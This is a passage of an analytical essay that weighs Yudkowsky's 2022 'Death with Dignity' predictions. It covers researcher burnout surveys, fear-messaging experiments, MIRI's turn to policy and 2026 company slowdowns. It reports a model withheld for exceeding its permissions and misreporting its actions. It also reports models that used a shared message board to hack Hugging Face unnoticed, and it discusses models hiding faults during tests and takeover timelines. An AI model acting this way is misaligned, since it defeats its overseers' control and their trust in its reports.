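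A more basic problem is that nobody knows how fast the field would have grown without the post. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later, and new funding and training programmes began in the same few years. McAleese's graphs show technical work starting to grow quickly around 2020, too early for the post to have caused it. They show non-technical work speeding up around 2023, and ChatGPT is the more obvious explanation for that.

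McAleese's model has the number of technical safety researchers growing by 21 per cent a year. One commenter compared this with the number of people making AI more capable, which they guessed was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year in the same boom. Pessimism could produce a gap like that by putting people off safety work, but so could the AI companies' much larger hiring budgets.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of discouragement when there are more applicants than jobs. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15 per cent of applicants around 2024 and 4 to 7 per cent more recently, according to a commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*. If a candidate despairs and withdraws, the programme can take the next on the list, so the number of researchers stays the same even though the field may have lost someone better. A researcher who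 stays but stops trying is also still counted.

### Burnout and hopelessness

Spencer Greenberg's team ran the most useful recent survey, of people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. Greenberg described the results on a 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

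Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but most found the work psychologically hard. The median respondent chose six difficulties from a list. The most common were trouble switching off after work (68 per cent), imposter syndrome (60 per cent) and burnout (59 per cent). More than half said their difficulties at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving.

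*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* lists hopelessness or depression (29 per cent) and fear of death (22 per cent) among the less common answers. More than twice as many people said they couldn't stop thinking about work as reported hopelessness or depression. If bleak forecasts mainly made people give up, you might expect hopelessness to come near the top. The answers fit Yudkowsky's account of having partly burned himself out better than they fit the idea of readers lying in bed because everything is lost.

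The survey reached only people who were still working, so it would have missed the MIT student who decided against AI safety after reading the post. Greenberg's team also did not pick a random sample, and people who find their work distressing may be more eager to answer questions about distress. The published results cover the work in general rather than the post, and they combine AI researchers with people who worry about factory farms.

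It isn't clear that fear of extinction causes most of the strain, either. One commenter compared the results with surveys of young academics. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45 per cent in Greenberg's survey. The commenter thought AI safety might simply be another field with long hours, competition for status and no job security.

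Someone replied that AI safety is much better funded than academia, so similar levels of distress suggest that the subject itself adds to the distress. The first commenter answered that many people in the field move between fellowships lasting only a few months. In one group of 18 MATS fellows, about 17 per cent were unemployed five months after finishing an extended placement. If insecure work explains most of the distress, a more cheerful forecast won't relieve much of it.

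A better survey would also ask respondents how likely they think extinction is, and check whether those who think it most likely are the least motivated. Even that wouldn't show that gloomy forecasts discourage people, since unhappy people may be more inclined to believe them.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Experiments can separate cause from effect, but the available ones used members of the public. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes one done for a master's degree at Oxford. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. One version focused on the danger, one described promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

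The frightening article raised readers' sense of the risk most. Nine per cent of those who read it rated the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the frightening and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or start a conversation about them.

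So fear did not turn these readers away, but a frightening article need not be hopeless. Johanna's readers were told that AI might go terribly wrong, while Yudkowsky's were told that it almost certainly would and that nobody had a plan. Saying you'll read more is also much easier than spending years on a research problem. Johanna urged caution about the results, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

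A smaller study examined responses to MIRI's own message. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard who came to hear Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections as well as drawing out his case, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

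Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went on largely unimpeded. Over an hour, the median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. People who became more pessimistic evidently didn't conclude, at least that evening, that trying was pointless.

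The effect depended on how much people already knew. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-identified experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The expert group is tiny and self-selected, but the pattern is plausible, because specialists have usually met the arguments before and learn little from another grim statement from MIRI. If the April post discouraged people by changing their beliefs, it probably did so mostly among students and newcomers.

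The study had no control group, its speaker was also one of its authors, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Soares was also arguing that disaster would follow *if* companies built superhuman AI, so the obvious response was to prevent them from building it. The 2022 post gave readers much less to act on.

Talk of extinction seems to do worse in trials that compare messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, argue that people protect themselves from reminders of death by dismissing them.

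The extinction message's last place in the ranking is a reason not to lead a public campaign with it, but doesn't show that it discourages anyone, since every message on the list could still make people more willing to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that members of the AI safety community, the people who matter most here, are unusual in being able to think about such dangers and stay effective. They didn't test this, and the community consists of people whom earlier warnings moved to act, so it excludes anyone who heard the same warnings and walked away.

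Garfinkel had a different worry, that exaggerated estimates would draw people away from other dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites a somewhat reassuring finding by Hoes and Gilardi that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harm AI does now. Funders and governments might still shift their attention, since their budgets are limited.

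### Doom and gloom about the climate

None of these AI studies measured effort. The closest experiment that did was about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a literary passage. One method was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to produce negative emotions.

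Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one. For each page they finished, the researchers paid to plant a tree.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other method. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group. In Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, members of the team suggested that one person's efforts might seem futile against such a large problem.

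This is close to what critics feared from Yudkowsky's post. The AI experiments can't rule it out because reading more, talking to a friend and agreeing that something is a priority all take little effort, like sharing a fact online. In both the climate and AI results, alarm can help with easy actions like these, and the harm appeared only when people had to work.

However, the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants may have had limited time to give. Two of these methods, an appeal to work together and a letter to a member of a future generation, weren't especially gloomy. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the harmful effects remained and five other methods appeared to help. Boredom and a sense of futility may both have reduced planting.

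The most worrying detail for AI researchers is that planting fell at every level of belief in climate change, even among people convinced of the problem. But most participants were recruited online and spent a few minutes on a task they hadn't chosen, while alignment researchers have colleagues, salaries and years of work behind them. A brief drop in effort after a grim message might disappear by the following week, or return with each new message.

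The climate message also included no idea like dignity that could make planting a single tree feel worthwhile. An experimenter could test whether dignity has that effect by giving everyone the same hopeless forecast, telling half of them about dignity, and comparing how long the two groups keep at a tedious task. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for the American participants in the climate experiment. The academics were better than the public at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. Readers who were certain in April 2022 that the post would demoralise people, or spur them on, were making the same kind of forecast.

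## What MIRI and the AI companies did afterwards

By 2023 some LessWrong readers were saying that MIRI had given up. A forum member started a discussion to argue that it hadn't, and several current and former MIRI employees joined in and described what the institute was doing.

### Had MIRI given up?

In December 2020 Soares had called the 2017 research programme largely a failure, but according to one employee, three people were still working full time on a surviving branch of it. MIRI was also still paying for Garrabrant's work on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning machine would think and act. It had also started the Visible Thoughts Project, which paid people to write long interactive stories that spelled out the reasoning behind each step, so that researchers could train AI systems to show their own reasoning. The project had produced two complete stories of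 1,000 steps each, and the employee admitted that it was not "a stunning exemplar of efficient success".

Outsiders could see little of this. One reader remembered MIRI writing up research and hosting workshops from 2013 to 2016, then going fairly quiet until 2021. Bensinger answered that publishing less didn't mean doing less, and that MIRI had concentrated on research from 2017 to 2020 and returned to communication in 2021. He thought some readers might have seen a continuous decline because they missed the research in the first period and discounted the writing in the second. Some did discount the writing, much of which argued that other people's plans wouldn't work. One commenter said that lightly edited conversations were not a substantial research output.

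The impression was partly right. In 2020 both Yudkowsky and Soares would have said they spent hours of every working day on technical research, and by 2023 neither would. Bensinger explained that neither man knew of a research programme promising enough to work on himself or to make the institute's overriding priority. Bensinger refused to call this giving up, because not knowing what to do is different from knowing and not wanting to do it. If somebody brought MIRI a good idea it could help with, he wrote, "we'd jump on it".

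He compared MIRI to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. If GiveDirectly found that its money wasn't reaching people efficiently and paused most of its payments while it looked for a better method, he argued, nobody should conclude that it had given up on poverty. But he allowed that the readers' description of MIRI in early 2023 was fair if "gave up" was used in an unusual sense, to mean that an organization has no strategy it really believes in and doubts that it will find one.

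Bensinger also explained why a plan was so hard to find. MIRI's leaders knew of no strategy with a sizeable chance of saving the world. The best of those with a tiny chance differed widely and tended to succeed only if MIRI's view of the problem was wrong in some particular way, so it was hard to choose actions that would help with many of them at once. In Q2, Yudkowsky had told people to prepare for lucky surprises in general rather than bet on one. That advice may still be right, but if few preparations help in many cases, it doesn't give people much to do.

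In January 2024 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was still describing the April post as a "fake MIRI strategy update" and a misleading "resignation to death". The commenter soon apologised for the tone but kept the comment up because more readers had marked it as right than as wrong. Another person replied that the April post had been "needlessly confusing" but not dishonest.

### From alignment research to a worldwide halt

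MIRI did find a plan it was willing to try, in policy, an area it had mostly written off. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and he gave a TED talk soon afterwards. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing.

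MIRI was surprised that many people who had never heard the argument reacted sensibly to it. Later that year Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum. Senators and their staff took notes at the forum, which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking attendees for their p(doom), meaning their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

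Bourgon published MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI that is smarter than people. One reason was that MIRI had even less hope than before that anybody would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-4 was more capable than some of its staff had expected. The other was that MIRI's campaigning had gone better than expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. This was very close to Yudkowsky's advice in 2022 to admit that the odds are terrible and take whichever option improves them most.

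Yudkowsky had also written in the post that alignment was not mainly a social and political problem. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook to destroy the world about a year later. MIRI never withdrew the technical part of this argument. But the part about Facebook depends on some developers being able to carry on after others stop, which a halt covering every country and company would prevent. This helps explain why MIRI wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would be enough. In 2021 Yudkowsky had thought a world united enough to stop was too remote to plan for. By 2024 MIRI thought it slightly less remote, so its own staff judged the earlier picture too gloomy on this point.

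One MIRI researcher disagreed with the change, arguing in a footnote to the strategy that the institute was better at research than at politics. Over the next one to three years, the researcher expected more to come from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks than from regulation. Nearly three years later this looks like a fairly good forecast, since company employees and executives have moved further than governments. No government has agreed to a halt, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in autumn 2026 that the US and China had begun a dialogue on AI and that six AI companies had signed a White House accord.

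A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if it talked only about how hard alignment is and researchers then seemed to make progress on it. The commenter argued that this would happen whether or not the progress was real, since most people couldn't tell, and that it would then be too late to switch to other arguments for slowing down. The commenter wanted MIRI to use some of those arguments straight away.

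MIRI's alignment research shrank. In late 2024 a member of its communications team told the Effective Altruism Forum that the institute's work included a new Technical Governance Team and some alignment research, "though much less than before". In May 2025 the new team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways governments might handle AI, including leaving things roughly as they are and a stand-off in which countries sabotage each other's projects. The team thought every option carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except one, in which governments build the means to switch off dangerous AI development and then use them. The team later drafted a treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances while letting people keep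 the AI applications that are safe today.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The title is conditional, and so is MIRI's standing position that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The 2022 post predicts, without this condition, that people will build it and die. The condition gives readers something to prevent, which the post hardly did, but it doesn't imply more optimism, because a person can believe the book's title and still expect somebody to build superintelligence.

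By June 2026 the book was available in seven other languages, with German and Mandarin editions on the way. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), published that month, describes the institute's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of frontier AI "and the need for a global halt". It also introduces AI StopWatch, a daily news service by MIRI's writers that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those other subjects would be more willing to listen to its main argument. This partly meets the commenter's request from two years earlier, although MIRI was using the other subjects to promote its old message, not replace it.

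Some supporters still found MIRI hard to follow. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for at least a rough account of the projects it considered too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI.

In autumn 2026 MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Its staff still hoped for survival but had mostly given up on achieving it through their own alignment research, the work MIRI was best known for. Readers who thought MIRI had given up on that research were therefore largely right.

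### Managers who did stop

In the post, Yudkowsky's most specific prediction about how companies behave is a scene at DeepMind in which managers hear a warning and carry on, partly because rivals are close behind.

OpenAI's managers faced a milder version of this choice in September 2026. They had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It was meant to do more complex work with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two kinds of test, which measured whether it kept to what it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).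 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Managers at a leading company received a warning and did not go ahead, though nobody had proved that the model had harmful goals and competitors were close behind. Their decision shows that companies will not always find a reason to continue, contrary to one possible reading of the scene.

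However, OpenAI's decision was easier than the one in the scene. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. It also soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. The managers in Yudkowsky's scene were deciding whether to shut down a project, which is a much bigger step than cancelling a launch. A capable enough system that is plotting against its operators is dangerous on the company's own computers, before any customer has used it.

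The scene ends with the warning sign disappearing. If the next model scores better, the developers may have fixed the fault, or the model may have learned not to show it during tests. Nobody can tell which from test scores alone, so this part of the prediction is hard to check even when the results are public.

Anthropic's delay two months later departs further from the scene in one respect, because no warning prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

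One reader wondered whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have finished one round of training and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure would give Anthropic a reason not to lie about the delay, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic gave up by delaying.

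### Why they would not stop for longer

The managers' worry about rivals has held up well. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Amodei similarly wrote that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Yudkowsky had guessed that the next developer would be about a year behind. He had Facebook in mind, and today the closest rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was about right on how little time one company could gain by stopping.

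In September Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. But in the November essay that announced the delay, he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

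A commenter on the six-week delay defended this position with numbers. Suppose AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 per cent if a competitor does. If Anthropic stops and the others don't, humanity's chance falls by 20 percentage points. The argument is sound if the figures are roughly right. On Yudkowsky's view, both figures would be close to zero, so Anthropic would gain almost nothing by staying in the race, while stopping might give everyone a few more months to live. The two sides could agree about the competition and still disagree about what a careful company should do.

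Amodei thinks the difference between the two figures depends on how well people do their jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers and governments can change the risk of disaster, and rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. Yudkowsky would accept that in principle, because dignity measures such changes. They disagree about how much good management can reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a company that sets a good example while racing also encourages everybody else to race.

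### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the company's researchers can use the models they already have. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. He thought a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement, because the US does not have a lead of many years over China.

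Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) added this rule to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to every new AI model. It is still short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

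Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the industry to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50. After reading Amodei's second essay, he changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85.

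These estimates depend on a model of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days deserves little trust. The general result is more believable, since a company that stops one activity and continues the others will lose less time than the stoppage lasts. In the post, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be more dignified if DeepMind and Anthropic really did back off. By that standard Anthropic earned some dignity in November, but only a small fraction of a bit if the forecasts are even roughly right.

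### Where the warnings came from

Yudkowsky wrote that Olah's research on the inner workings of AI systems would, at the rate it was going, at best let somebody give a very speculative warning. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra gave a firmer warning, but they measured the model's behavior, and OpenAI's public explanation did not rest on findings about the model's inner workings.

Mowshowitz describes another case from 2026 in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and noticed only after they had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their computer-security skills. In the terms of "Death with Dignity", this was a fairly undignified way to find out, because neither examining the models' internals nor routine monitoring had revealed the problem first.

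Amodei still says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well developers can see what it "is actually doing". He is therefore relying on this kind of research to do more than Yudkowsky thought it could. To show that Yudkowsky underestimated it, researchers would need to find a dangerous plan inside a model before the model acted on it, with enough confidence to convince sceptical managers. Neither OpenAI case comes close to that, so these events are consistent with Yudkowsky's remark but don't prove it.

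The Hugging Face incident is harder to fit with another part of Yudkowsky's case. He gave particular alignment schemes a low chance of working partly because he believed the first serious failure would kill everyone. In this incident, models escaped their makers' control in a small way, and many of the people who found out became more careful, which is how engineers usually learn. Yudkowsky can reply that people learn little about a system strong enough to do lasting damage by studying one that is too weak to do it. Nothing that has happened so far can show whether he is right.

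### Whether anyone listened

In the post, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen, in the end, to the people who understood the danger, because there would always be "more comforting voices". The 1,386 signatures, the Senate forum and Amodei's essays all count against the prediction that nobody would listen, although he said "in the end", so it could still prove right. He also wrote that persuasion wouldn't be enough even if he was wrong about this. The comforting voices did appear, sometimes from the people giving the warnings. Amodei asked for a slowdown and also wrote, in the second essay, that the right choices could make the risks very small.

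Yudkowsky also warned readers not to expect a sharp shock to make people much more reasonable. The events of 2026 fit that warning fairly well. That summer's incidents and the speed of progress changed minds, and companies became somewhat more careful, but they didn't stop, as MIRI and the AI Futures Project thought necessary.

Yudkowsky's claim that humanity wouldn't "even try very hard" is too vague to mark as right or wrong, but he did suggest a standard. He wrote that on a more dignified planet, thousands of the brilliant young people who now go into theoretical physics would work on the real problems of alignment instead. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, which is well short of that even if all of them were working on what Yudkowsky would call real problems.

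### What has not happened yet

Yudkowsky gave no date for human extinction, so humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against him. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. Someone who accepted that forecast and was certain that AGI would kill everyone should still have expected to be alive in December 2026.

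His technical argument has not really been tested either. He claimed that rewarding a system for looking friendly will not make it want to be friendly once its abilities far exceed anything in its training. GPT-6.1 Astra kept to its limits less well than the previous model, which is a small step in the direction he predicted. But people detected the fault and withheld the model, and his argument is about systems too capable for people to catch and contain in this way.

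Some forecasters now expect the test soon. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

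Christiano, who had disagreed with most of the post's factual claims, now also thinks the problem is urgent. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said in November 2026 that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. He did not say that a takeover was nearly certain. METR has also been able to measure the acceleration as it happened, which is more like the continuous growth Christiano expected in 2021 than the sudden jump Yudkowsky predicted.
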